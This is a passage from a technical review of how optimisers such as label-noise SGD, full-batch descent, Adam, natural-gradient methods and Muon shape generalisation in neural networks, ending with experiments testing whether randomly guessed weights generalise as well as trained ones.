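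The original proof covered about η^(−1.6) steps, too few for the weights to move appreciably when η is small. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved that training with label noise eventually comes close to a stationary point of the loss plus a penalty, which is the trace term above when η is small. At larger learning rates the penalty falls more heavily on the largest eigenvalues. They also started a ResNet-18 at two solutions with 100 per cent training accuracy on CIFAR-10. One came from full-batch training and had 76 per cent test accuracy, and the other was reached after first memorising random labels and had 48 per cent. Training with labels flipped with probability 0.2 matched ordinary SGD from the better start and came within one percentage point of its test accuracy from the worse one. In these runs, test accuracy rose as the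 trace fell.

This result applies to SGD with noise deliberately added to the labels. With ordinary mini-batch noise, SGD cycles forever in one constructed example, so no fixed penalty can describe its bias in general.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, followed the drift over the full η⁻² steps it needs and found a case where it provably improves generalisation. They used the model of Woodworth and colleagues, with coefficients βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ². The trace is a weighted sum of the pᵢ² + qᵢ², and the smallest value of pᵢ² + qᵢ² for a given coefficient is |βᵢ|. Reducing the trace therefore favours a small weighted ℓ1 norm, and hence sparse solutions. To generalise, gradient descent from large starting weights needs a number of examples proportional to the number of features d. With label noise, training from any starting weights needs only on the order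 of r ln d, where r is the number of features that matter. The network can reach zero training error quickly in the lazy regime and find the sparse solution afterwards, but the second stage takes far longer than the first.

A small trace does not always mean good generalisation, though. In a task that Wen and colleagues built, some of the flattest networks only memorised the training set.

### Matching SGD without noise

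In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested whether training without mini-batch noise could match SGD. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the usual random cropping and flipping. The table shows accuracy on held-out images after each successive change to the full-batch training.

| Training | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
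| Full batch, same number of epochs | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training and gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| With gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| With gradient penalty and doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| With the penalty on groups of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping kept training stable here by shortening any step whose gradient was longer than a set limit. The penalty is the mini-batch term of Smith and colleagues, computed on groups of 128 or 32 images that stay the same throughout training, so it keeps the structure of mini-batches without their randomness.

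Longer training and clipping closed about 18 points of the 20-point accuracy gap between full-batch training and SGD. By then the training loss was similar to that of SGD, so most of the gap came from poor optimisation. Closing the two points that remained at similar training loss took both the penalty and a higher learning rate. Without the penalty, doubling the learning rate slightly lowered accuracy.

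The images still varied at random in these runs, so Geiping and colleagues repeated the experiment on a fixed data set with ten altered copies of every image. Full-batch training, now fully deterministic, reached 95.11 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.20 per cent for SGD on the same data. Without the altered copies, it reached 89.17 per cent, better than SGD with default settings (84.32 per cent) but slightly worse than SGD after retuning (90.07 per cent). It also matched or beat SGD on two deeper ResNets and a DenseNet, but scored about half a percentage point lower on a VGG network.

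Mini-batch noise is therefore not necessary for good generalisation on CIFAR-10. Simple random noise is not sufficient either, since adding it to full-batch gradients changed the accuracy from 75.42 per cent to 61.41 per cent in one version and 79.25 per cent in another. The experiment is weaker evidence that SGD works through this particular penalty. Adding the penalty to SGD made almost no difference (95.81 per cent), as we would expect if SGD already had the same bias, but also if the network had little room left to improve. The full-batch method is far slower than SGD, and Geiping and colleagues offer it only as evidence about theory.

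*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) makes a less controlled comparison, training four small networks on MNIST with SGD and with a full-batch method that estimates curvature. The full-batch method reached much lower training loss, but when each run was stopped at its lowest test loss, the two methods had similar test losses. In three of the four networks, the full-batch method's test loss rose sharply after that point. The two methods differ in optimiser type as well as noise, so the experiment cannot show which caused the overfitting.

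### Language-model pre-training

These experiments all concern networks that can fit their training set. Language-model pre-training uses mostly fresh text, so a lower training loss also helps on new text, and less noise could be an advantage. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied transformers with 93 million and 170 million weights, using batches of 0.49 million to 7.8 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

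They found that sharpness started high and fell early in training, the opposite of the progressive sharpening that Cohen and colleagues saw in small networks. A large learning rate at this stage made the loss jump and stall, which explains why language models need warm-up. Over most of the range they tested, a higher peak learning rate needed a proportionally longer warm-up.

Later in training, the batch size mattered more. After 20,480 steps, the 170-million-weight models trained on small batches lay in wider basins, where the loss rose more slowly as the weights moved in a random direction. The models trained on large batches lay in deeper basins and had lower loss on held-out text, so the flatter models performed worse. This comparison held the number of steps fixed, so models with the largest batches trained on about 160 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for the smallest, and small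 batches trained faster per token.

Zhou and colleagues explain the trade-off by treating SGD as random motion at a temperature τ proportional to η/B. After a long time, the probability of being in a given basin is proportional to e^(−F/τ), where

F = L + (τ/2) ln det H

Here L is the loss at the bottom of the basin and det H, the determinant of the Hessian there, is the product of its eigenvalues. If one basin is deeper by 0.01 but its ln det H is larger by 10, then at τ = 0.001 training is about 150 times as likely to be in the deeper basin. At τ = 0.004, it is about 12 times as likely to be in the other, wider basin. The formula assumes a vanishingly small learning rate, a special form of noise and enough time to move between basins, so it is more useful for illustrating the trade-off than for predicting a real run.

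To test the role of η/B more directly, they divided the learning rate by 16 partway through training, multiplied the batch size by 16, or divided the learning rate by 4 and multiplied the batch size by 4. All three changes reduce η/B by a factor of 16, and the loss curves were nearly identical. Dividing the learning rate by only 4 gave a visibly different curve. Based on this, they started with small batches and enlarged them late in training, when progress had slowed. This reached nearly the same loss as using the largest batch throughout, with about a quarter of the tokens. In runs with a fixed number of steps, the loss curves converged once the batch size had reached the same level, regardless of when it increased. Their theory does not fully explain this.

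## Do faster optimisers generalise worse?

Besides using larger batches, engineers shorten training by preconditioning, which evens out the curvature. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017), Ashia Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam and similar methods, which precondition by scaling the step separately for each weight, often did worse on new data than SGD, even when they reached a lower training loss.

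They also constructed a linear problem in which the difference is extreme. Every label is +1 or −1. The first feature of each input equals the label, and the next two are always 1. Each example also has private features, which are zero in every other example. Examples labelled +1 have one private feature, and examples labelled −1 have five. Only the first feature is useful for classifying new examples.

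Suppose 60 training examples are positive and 40 negative. The adaptive methods reach a perfect fit in which every weight has the same size, 1/4, because each weight's step depends on the sign of its slope and hardly on the slope's size. The first three weights are positive, and each private weight has the sign of its example's label. On a new example the private weights are still zero, so the score is 3/4 if the label is +1 and 1/4 if it is −1. The model therefore always predicts +1 and is wrong on 40 per cent of new examples. Plain gradient descent reaches the smallest perfect fit, which puts a weight of 0.97 on the first feature and 0.01 on each of the next two, and it classifies every new example correctly.

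### Weight decay and tuning

One reply was that the usual comparison handicapped Adam when the loss included a weight decay penalty. Adam divides the slope of this penalty by the same factor as the slope of the loss, which is roughly the typical size of the weight's gradient. If two weights have the same value but typical gradients of 10 and 0.1, the penalty shrinks the first weight 100 times more slowly than the second. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter proposed AdamW in 2017, which applies weight decay separately:

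w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η m/(√v + ε)

Here λ is the decay strength, m and v are running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The change often improves generalisation, and AdamW has become a standard baseline.

The constant ε also matters for fair tuning. If ε is much larger than √v, Adam divides every weight's step by almost the same number and behaves like gradient descent with momentum. A thorough search that includes ε should therefore never find Adam worse than momentum, and Dami Choi and colleagues confirmed this experimentally in 2019. Their result shows that earlier rankings depended on how much tuning each method had received. It is a weak defence of fast optimisers, though, because Adam with a large ε no longer scales each weight's step separately, which was supposed to make it fast.

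The ranking of optimisers also depends on the network. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, tuned the learning rate and schedule for each optimiser and tested the networks on corrupted photographs. SGD did better than Adam on a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, but worse on a vision transformer.

### Whitened data

Adam corrects for curvature one weight at a time, while exact second-order methods correct for all of it, which makes their effect on generalisation easier to analyse. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) proved in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* that these exact methods can discard information a network needs.

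The proof concerns any network whose first layer is fully connected. This layer multiplies each input by a weight matrix, and Z denotes the resulting signals for all the training inputs. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the signals change by

Z ← Z − ηGK

where G is the slope of the loss with respect to Z, and K is the table of dot products between every pair of training inputs. The inputs themselves do not appear. If the random starting weights favour no direction, the starting signals also depend on the inputs only through K. The rest of the network therefore learns about the training inputs only through these dot products and the labels, whatever its design or loss function. Its predictions on new inputs depend in addition on their dot products with the training inputs.

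Whitening transforms the data to remove correlations between features and give every direction the same variance. If there are no more examples than features, it makes all the training inputs perpendicular and equally long, so K is the identity matrix whatever the images are. As in the kernel argument, one step then fits any labels, and the network learns nothing that generalises to new inputs. If the whitening also uses the test inputs, they become perpendicular to the training inputs, and the network can do no better than chance.

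When a dataset has more examples than features, whitening removes only part of its information. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features. By Wadia and colleagues' count, 4,000 such images can be compressed to about 7.6 million numbers without changing what a network can learn from them, and whitening reduces this to 2.9 million. With 50,000 images, whitening reduces the count only from 149 million to 144 million, so by this measure it should hardly matter.

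The link with optimisers is exact for linear models trained on squared error. A Newton step on the original data changes the predictions in the same way as a plain gradient step on whitened data. Very wide networks behave like linear models in their weights, with one feature per weight, so they usually have far more features than examples.

In the experiments, whitening let fully connected networks reach a given training accuracy in fewer epochs, up to about 100 times fewer on large training sets. However, a 20 per cent gap in test performance on CIFAR-10 remained even with ten times as many examples as features, so the count above understates the harm. A small convolutional network also reached its best validation loss about 100 times sooner with an exact second-order method than with gradient descent, but its test loss was higher.

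Linear models with more examples than features have only one best fit, and both methods reach it. Whitening hurts generalisation because it makes learning equally fast in all directions, which removes the benefit of early stopping, as in the two-weight valley.

Engineers rarely use the exact method. They usually add damping, which divides the gradient in each direction by (1 − λ)μ + λ instead of the curvature μ, where λ now lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, directions with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01 learn at relative speeds of 1.98, 1 and 0.02, compared with 100, 1 and 0.01 under gradient descent. The steepest directions no longer limit the step size, and the flattest ones still learn slowly. On 10,240 CIFAR-10 images, Wadia and colleagues found that damping with λ near 0.5 took fewer steps than gradient descent and gave a lower test loss.

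### Noisy labels and misaligned signals

Whether to favour high-variance directions depends on where the useful signal lies. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) analyses this exactly for linear regression with more features than examples. It compares gradient descent with natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. In linear regression, this matrix is the covariance of the features over the full data distribution, not just the training set.

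Gradient descent started from zero reaches the perfect fit with the smallest weights, while natural gradient descent reaches the one whose predictions are smallest on average over the source. For both, the test error against the true rule is the sum of the variance, which is the error added by noise in the training labels, and the bias, which is the error that would remain without that noise.

In the one-point regression example, with input (2, 1), suppose the two features are uncorrelated and have variances 4 and 1. The preconditioned step is then a natural gradient step. The table gives the mean squared error on new inputs.

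| Source of error | Gradient descent | Natural gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Bias if the true rule is (1, 0) | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| Bias if the true rule is (0, 1) | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| Variance, for label noise of variance 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Gradient descent generalises better than natural gradient descent if the signal lies in the high-variance feature, and worse if it lies in the low-variance feature. Natural gradient descent is also less sensitive to label noise.

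Amari and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds as the numbers of features and examples grow together. With γ features per example and label noise of variance σ², the variance of the final fit is at least

σ²/(γ − 1)

for a broad class of preconditioners, and natural gradient descent attains this minimum. With 2 features per example it equals σ², and with 1.1 it is ten times as large. No preconditioner minimises the bias in every case. The best one matches the typical size of the true coefficients in each direction, which nobody knows in advance. If all coefficients are typically the same size, gradient descent is best. If they are larger in the low-variance directions, natural gradient descent can be. A part of the true rule that the model cannot express acts like extra label noise and also favours natural gradient descent.

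They then trained small ReLU networks (students) on labels produced by another network (the teacher), using MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. As they added noise to the labels, test error rose faster with gradient descent than with natural gradient descent. Natural gradient descent also did better when the teacher was too complex for the student to copy, and when the teacher's weights lay in directions where the student's gradients were small. These results match the linear theory, but the theory does not prove that they must occur in networks.

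This advantage requires preconditioning with the true covariance. If the preconditioner is estimated from the training examples alone, linear regression reaches the same fit as it would with gradient descent, but sooner. Amari and colleagues therefore estimated the Fisher matrix from 100,000 extra unlabelled images. With fewer extra images, their results were closer to those of gradient descent.

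In kernel regression, they showed that a preconditioner between the two methods can speed up generalisation, not just training. For one level of smoothness of the true function, gradient descent needs on the order of n^(2/3) steps for n training examples, while the preconditioned method needs on the order of ln n. With 10,000 examples, that is about 460 steps against 9, ignoring constants. Both methods then have an error of order n^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The faster method generalises as well as gradient descent here, but only if training stops at the right time and the preconditioner suits the problem.

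*How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (Yoshida and Nitanda, 2025) compares common optimisers by treating each as if it multiplied the gradient by the p-th power of the data's covariance. The value of p is 0 for gradient descent, roughly −0.5 for Adam, −1 for second-order methods and 1 for sharpness-aware minimisation. A direction's influence on what the first layer learns is then proportional to s^(p+1), where s is the data's variance in that direction. If two directions have variances of 10 and 0.1, the first has 100 times the influence of the second under gradient descent, about 10 times under Adam and the same influence under a second-order method.

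One experiment used MNIST digits with faint added noise, in a different pattern for each digit class, so that either the digit or the noise revealed the label. All the optimisers reached nearly perfect accuracy on validation images of the same kind. When the test images carried the wrong noise, sharpness-aware minimisation did best, followed by gradient descent and then the second-order methods. When the noise matched the label but the digit did not, the order reversed. Optimisers that perform equally well on ordinary test data can therefore rely on different features, and this harms accuracy only when the data change.

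### Muon

The fast optimiser that now matters most is Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. It treats each weight matrix as a whole. Let M be the running average of the gradient for one matrix, and let M = UΣVᵀ be its singular value decomposition, in which the diagonal matrix Σ holds the strengths of the gradient's components. Muon replaces all the non-zero strengths with 1:

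W ← W − ηUVᵀ

Muon orthogonalises the gradient, which means it gives all the gradient's components equal strength. If the gradient has two components with strengths 100 and 1, plain gradient descent moves 100 times as far along the first as along the second, while Muon moves equally far along both. Computing the components at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications. Engineers usually use Adam to train the weights that Muon doesn't update, such as the vectors that represent tokens.

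Ruan and colleagues report that Muon trains language models nearly twice as fast as Adam. Developers have used it to train DeepSeek-V4 and the trillion-weight Kimi K2.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, examined what this speed changes by analysing a simplified Muon, without momentum and with exact orthogonalisation, on the product of two matrices. In the matrix example earlier in the report, plain descent learned a component of strength s after a time of about 1/s. Under simplified Muon, every component starts near zero and grows as t² until it reaches its strength, at a time of about √s. The table compares the two methods on the four components of that example, the weakest of which represents noise. Times are comparable only within a column, because the two methods scale their steps differently.

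| Final strength s | Time to half strength, plain descent from 10⁻⁶ | Time to half strength, simplified Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 (noise) | 108 | 0.16 |

Simplified Muon is fast because it avoids the long waits near saddle points, but it finishes learning the components in the reverse of the order under plain descent. By the time the noise component is complete, the three real components have reached only 2.5, 5 and 10 per cent of their strengths. Early stopping therefore cannot separate the pattern from the noise, although it could under plain descent.

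Muon can also favour simpler solutions, because it quickly removes components that the data do not support. Sabanayagam and Lucey studied such components when they start above zero. With two matrices, plain descent takes 450 units of time to reduce one from 0.01 to 0.001, because its step shrinks with the component. Muon's step does not shrink, so it removes the component completely in 0.1 units.

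### Spurious pixels and unseen pairs

Dragutinović and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits with one extra pixel, whose position revealed the label. They used full Muon with mini-batches and tracked accuracy on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon because it relied on the digit alone for much longer. When the pixel was brighter, Muon did better. The pixel was then the stronger feature, so SGD learned it first, while Muon still learned the pixel and the digit together. The pattern also held when only 90 or 95 per cent of the training images had the pixel.

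These are peak accuracies, and to stop at the peak an engineer would need images without the pixel, which the training source doesn't provide. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which features each optimiser learns first than of which optimiser an engineer should choose.

A second experiment tested whether a network finds structure that several tasks share. The network had seven input domains and seven output domains, a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound. Each domain encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the task was always the same mapping from numbers to output vectors. Each domain had its own layer, but all shared one hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 possible input-output domain pairs.

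Both SGD and simplified Muon fitted the training pairs perfectly. SGD also gave the right outputs for the 35 unseen pairs, and its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, matching the four numbers. Simplified Muon failed on the unseen pairs, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank. Under plain gradient descent, a component that helps fit many pairs gets a gradient from each of them, so it grows faster than one that helps fit a single pair, and training favours the shared solution. Orthogonalisation removes this advantage by giving every component a step of the same size.

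In this case, two methods reach the same training loss and the faster one generalises worse. However, the difference is in generalisation to combinations absent from training, rather than in ordinary test error.

The evidence from transformers is weaker. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small transformer to count in steps of various sizes around a cycle of eight numbers. It learned to count forwards by 1, 2 and 3 and backwards by 1 and 3. When trained with SGD, it could also count backwards by 2, which it had never seen. It could not when trained with Muon or Adam, so the failure is not specific to Muon. But SGD's advantage disappeared when they switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation or added feed-forward layers, all of which real language models use.

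Mini-batch noise may restore some of the information about the relative sizes of gradient components that orthogonalisation removes. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, point out that Muon reduces each component of the gradient to its sign. Without noise, components of 0.1 and 0.2 both become +1. If we add random noise of standard deviation 1 before taking the sign, the results average 0.08 and 0.16. The average update is then nearly proportional to the gradient, as long as the gradient is small compared with the noise.

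In the model of two matrices with strong noise, a component of strength s reaches half its strength after a time of about 1.76/√s, so stronger components are still learned first. The noise component in the table takes about three times as long as the weakest real one, compared with eight times as long under plain descent. The gap widens in products of more matrices. Smaller batches also led to features of lower effective rank in vision transformers and language models. But the routing network in the previous experiment still memorised when trained with simplified Muon on batches of only 14 examples, so small batches do not guarantee that a network learns shared structure instead of memorising.

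### Rare facts and transferable features

An advantage of learning everything at once is that the model learns rare patterns earlier. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained language models with 160 million weights and used Muon for only some of the matrices. In a transformer, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens a token draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them. Feed-forward layers then process each token separately. The table gives the validation loss after 10,000 steps for models with two kinds of feed-forward layer.

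| Matrices trained with Muon, the rest with Adam | Ordinary feed-forward layers | Gated feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 3.884 |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 3.852 |
| Value and output | 3.764 | 3.687 |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.586 | 3.531 |
| All of these | 3.565 | 3.513 |

About 94 per cent of the improvement came from the value, output and feed-forward matrices, which earlier research had identified as the places where a transformer stores facts. A simple model of such a matrix is a sum of components, one for each fact. A fact that appears often in the text produces a strong component in the gradient and a rare fact produces a weak one, but Muon takes equal steps along both. In a test where some classes were much rarer than others, Muon and Adam both did well on the common classes, and Muon did better on the rare ones. Wang and colleagues proved that Muon learns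 all classes evenly in a one-layer model, whereas the balance under Adam depends on how the inputs are represented.

Their comparison uses equal steps rather than equal training loss, so it mainly measures speed. This is less of a weakness here than on CIFAR-10, because language models train mostly on fresh text.

Ruan and colleagues tested whether Muon learns better features than Adam and SGD. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and language models with 124 million and 354 million weights on web text, giving each optimiser the same training budget. On corrupted images and text with typing errors, Muon had the best average result for all four models, although SGD did slightly better on two families of image corruption with the ResNet. They then froze the vision networks and trained linear classifiers on their features for four new data sets. Muon's features matched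 or beat those of Adam and SGD in all eight combinations.

Muon's features were also spread over more directions, with an average effective rank of 6.9 in the vision transformer, compared with 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. In the routing task a high effective rank went with memorisation, and here it goes with better transfer. These findings are compatible because a network that keeps only the strongest features does well if the new examples need the same features, while one that also keeps weak ones has more features that a new task could use. Yoshida and Nitanda found something similar when they trained a network on one task, froze its first layer and moved to another task whose signal lay in a different direction. The best preconditioner for the first task depended on where the signal was, but p = −1 was always best for the second because it had treated all directions equally.

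### Each optimiser has its own margin

Plain gradient descent favours a large margin relative to the Euclidean norm of the weights. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) found that Adam favours a large margin relative to the largest single weight, and Muon favours one relative to the largest singular value of any weight matrix.

Their theorems cover two-class problems and homogeneous networks with smooth units, such as squared ReLUs. They assume very small steps, a learning rate that falls quickly enough, and weights that converge in direction. The limiting direction then satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the relevant margin, as Lyu and Li proved for gradient descent and the ordinary margin. The result for Adam also omits the constant ε. If ε dominates the denominator late in training, the bias is again towards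 maximising the ordinary margin.

Adam's tendency to keep the largest weight small also produced the equal weights in the example of Wilson and colleagues. No general result shows that one kind of margin leads to lower test error than another, so the theorems can't be used to rank the optimisers. Which margin works better depends on the data, as did the choice between sparse and small fits.

### Switching optimiser for fine-tuning

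An optimiser's results can also depend on which optimiser trained the model before it. Most open language models were pretrained with Adam, and Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, tested how well Muon fine-tunes a model pretrained with Adam. They pretrained two 561-million-weight language models, one with each optimiser, and fine-tuned both on Wikipedia text. The table shows perplexity on held-out text (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token) as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning, so lower is better.

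| Fine-tuning method | Model pretrained with Muon | Model pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon, low-rank changes only | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Adam, low-rank changes only | 0.733 | 0.721 |

When all the weights could change, keeping the original optimiser was slightly better in both columns. The difference can be larger elsewhere. Llama 2-7B, which was pretrained with Adam, solved 61.7 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems after fine-tuning with Adam and 57.4 per cent after fine-tuning with Muon. The two optimisers were level on commonsense questions.

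Qu and colleagues think the mismatched optimiser disrupts what the model learned in pretraining, because the two optimisers produce weights with different structure. After a switch of optimiser, the best learning rate was lower and larger rates did more damage. The LoRA results in the last two rows of the table fit this explanation. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only a small low-rank correction. It narrowed the gap between matched and mismatched optimisers by 39 per cent for the model pretrained with Muon and by 78 per cent for the other. With LoRA, Llama 2-7B scored about 59.6 per cent on the mathematics problems with either optimiser.

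Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned all their language models with Adam. This mismatch should have handicapped the models pretrained with Muon, but they still had lower perplexity on all three fine-tuning data sets.

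## Would networks generalise without gradient descent?

Two optimisers can fit the same training data perfectly and still differ on new examples, as Muon and SGD did when some combinations of inputs and outputs were missing from training. According to a rival explanation of generalisation, such differences are secondary because the design of the network and the training data make solutions that generalise far more numerous than those that don't. Almost any method that fits the data would therefore find a good solution, and training speed would have little bearing on which perfect fit it reaches.

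In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested what they call the volume hypothesis, the hypothesis that, among all weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up a much larger volume than those that generalise poorly. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) had already criticised work on optimisers for considering only small differences among good solutions.

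### Counting the settings behind each function

Suppose, for example, that a network has two inputs, three hidden ReLU units and one output, and that every weight is either 0 or 1. Each unit has two input weights and one output weight, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible settings. If the inputs are never negative, the network predicts β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where β₁ is the number of units whose output weight and first input weight are both 1, and β₂ is the same count for the second input weight.

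The 512 settings produce only 16 functions, and some functions come from many more settings than others. The network predicts zero everywhere in 125 settings, but only one setting gives β = (3, 3). A unit with an output weight of 0 contributes nothing whatever its input weights are, so a function that needs few active units leaves many weights free to take any value. Drawing the weights at random therefore gives each function a probability before any data is used, and this distribution is called the function-space prior.

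Only two functions fit the training example x = (2, 1) with label 2. They are β = (1, 0), with 75 settings, and β = (0, 2), with 15. If we draw weights at random until they fit the example, we get (1, 0) in 83 per cent of cases, without an optimiser. Whether this is good depends on the true rule. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) argue more generally that a network's bias towards simple functions is the real explanation for generalisation, and that the large volume of good solutions follows from this bias when the true rule is simple.

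The training speed of random guessing is the number of guesses it takes to fit the data. If the true rule is (1, 0), each guess computes that rule with probability 75/512, so guessing takes at most about 7 attempts on average, however many training examples there are. If the true rule is (0, 2), it takes at most about 34. As Pakman and colleagues explain, the procedure in effect chooses from a list of about as many functions as there are guesses, and the number of examples it needs to generalise grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Fast training therefore does predict generalisation for this method. The probability that a single guess fits the training data, here 90/512, is a form of marginal likelihood, the quantity behind the function-space bound that did best in Zhang and Louis's tests.

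Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a version for ReLU networks with continuous weights. They draw a network of width W and depth D uniformly at random from all those that fit n training labels to within a small tolerance, with every weight inside a fixed range. Suppose a smaller network, of width w and depth d, already describes the true rule closely. The probability that the large network is off by more than the tolerance on a new input is then at most of order

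wdWD/n

up to logarithms. For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. The proof counts the many large networks that contain a working copy of the small one. With continuous weights, exact copies have zero volume, so the proof also has to show that the small network computes nearly the same function when all its weights shift slightly.

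The result still holds when some labels are wrong, because a network can fit each wrong label by adding a narrow spike at that point, which leaves its other predictions almost unchanged. But if a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound settles at around Wε. At a width W of 1,000, it is informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

### Guessing the weights

Chiang and colleagues tried random guessing on real images, using LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, and training sets of 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and repeated this until the network classified all the training images correctly. The guessed networks had test accuracy similar to that of networks trained with SGD. Fitting the training images does not guarantee this accuracy, since the same LeNet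 can fit them and misclassify all 10,000 test images.

Guessing soon takes too much computation. If a random network has an even chance of labelling each image correctly, only one guess in 4.3 billion fits 32 images. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used searches that need no gradients, such as changing one weight at a time, and again found similar accuracy. They acknowledge that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis, because such searches do not sample solutions in proportion to their volume.

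Chiang and colleagues also compared guessed networks with SGD-trained ones only within bands of similar training loss, after rescaling the weights of each layer, as they explain in slides for a talk on the work. Without the bands, SGD would have done much better, because most guessed networks had a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a more serious problem. Chiang and colleagues had also started SGD from unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. Large weights make the network's outputs large, so the loss is tiny as soon as every training image is classified correctly. The gradients then vanish and SGD in effect stops early, with a small margin. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for guessing.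 With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guessing, because multiplying a layer by a constant leaves the predicted class unchanged, so guessing made more than four times as many errors as SGD with standard starting weights.

They also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training images. Further training improved test accuracy in almost every case. In this setting, the solutions that SGD tends to reach are clearly better than typical ones.

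### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network. Making it wider improved SGD's accuracy and increased its margins, but left guessing about as accurate as before. Making it deeper reduced the accuracy of guessing, and SGD's accuracy fell or stayed the same. They attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser and the harm of depth to the architecture, at least for training sets this small.

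Alexander, Slutzky, Ran-Milo and Cohen studied the same question theoretically in 2025, using matrix factorisation. They proved that random guessing generalises worse as the matrices get wider and better as the product gets deeper. To their knowledge, the width result was the first case in which guessing is provably worse than gradient descent.

Two facts about random matrices suggest why. In a product of two very wide matrices, each entry is a sum of many independent random terms, so the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers and the known ones don't help predict the missing ones. In a product of many matrices of fixed size, the largest singular value comes to dominate. For 2 × 2 matrices with independent Gaussian entries, on average, each extra factor doubles the ratio of the larger singular value to the smaller. After 20 factors the ratio is typically around a million, and the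 product is almost exactly rank 1. If the hidden matrix is also rank 1, the known entries then nearly determine the missing ones.

The effect of depth in that model therefore depends on the hidden matrix having low rank. Small sets of images may offer nothing comparable, which may be why Peleg and Hein found the opposite for depth. Adding width can also work against guessing in the tiny network. With k hidden units, the ratio of settings that give (1, 0) to settings that give (0, 2) is 10/(k − 1), so (0, 2) is the more common fit from 12 units onwards.

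### Larger training sets

The case for the volume hypothesis looks better with more data. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used molecular dynamics, a simulation method from physics, to estimate how much of the weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the typical network often performed at least as well on new data as one trained with SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one case it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

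Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict with Peleg and Hein. They trained convolutional networks with about 76,000 or 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, on 30, 300 or 600 images in ten classes. Simple guessing is hopeless at this size, so they estimated g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, with the Wang–Landau algorithm:

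1. Flip a few weights at random, which moves the network from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′).
2. Accept the move with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates of g. Otherwise keep the old weights.
3. Multiply the estimate of g at the resulting position by a factor f > 1, which makes another visit there less likely.
4. When all combinations have had a similar number of visits, replace f by its square root and continue until f is almost 1.

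At perfect training accuracy, g peaks sharply at one test accuracy, so a randomly chosen network that fits the training data almost certainly has a test accuracy close to that peak. For the smallest network, the table compares the peak accuracy with the average test accuracy after full-batch gradient training with Adam.

| Data | Training images | Random fit | Gradient training | Difference in points | Errors of random fit relative to gradient training |
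|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
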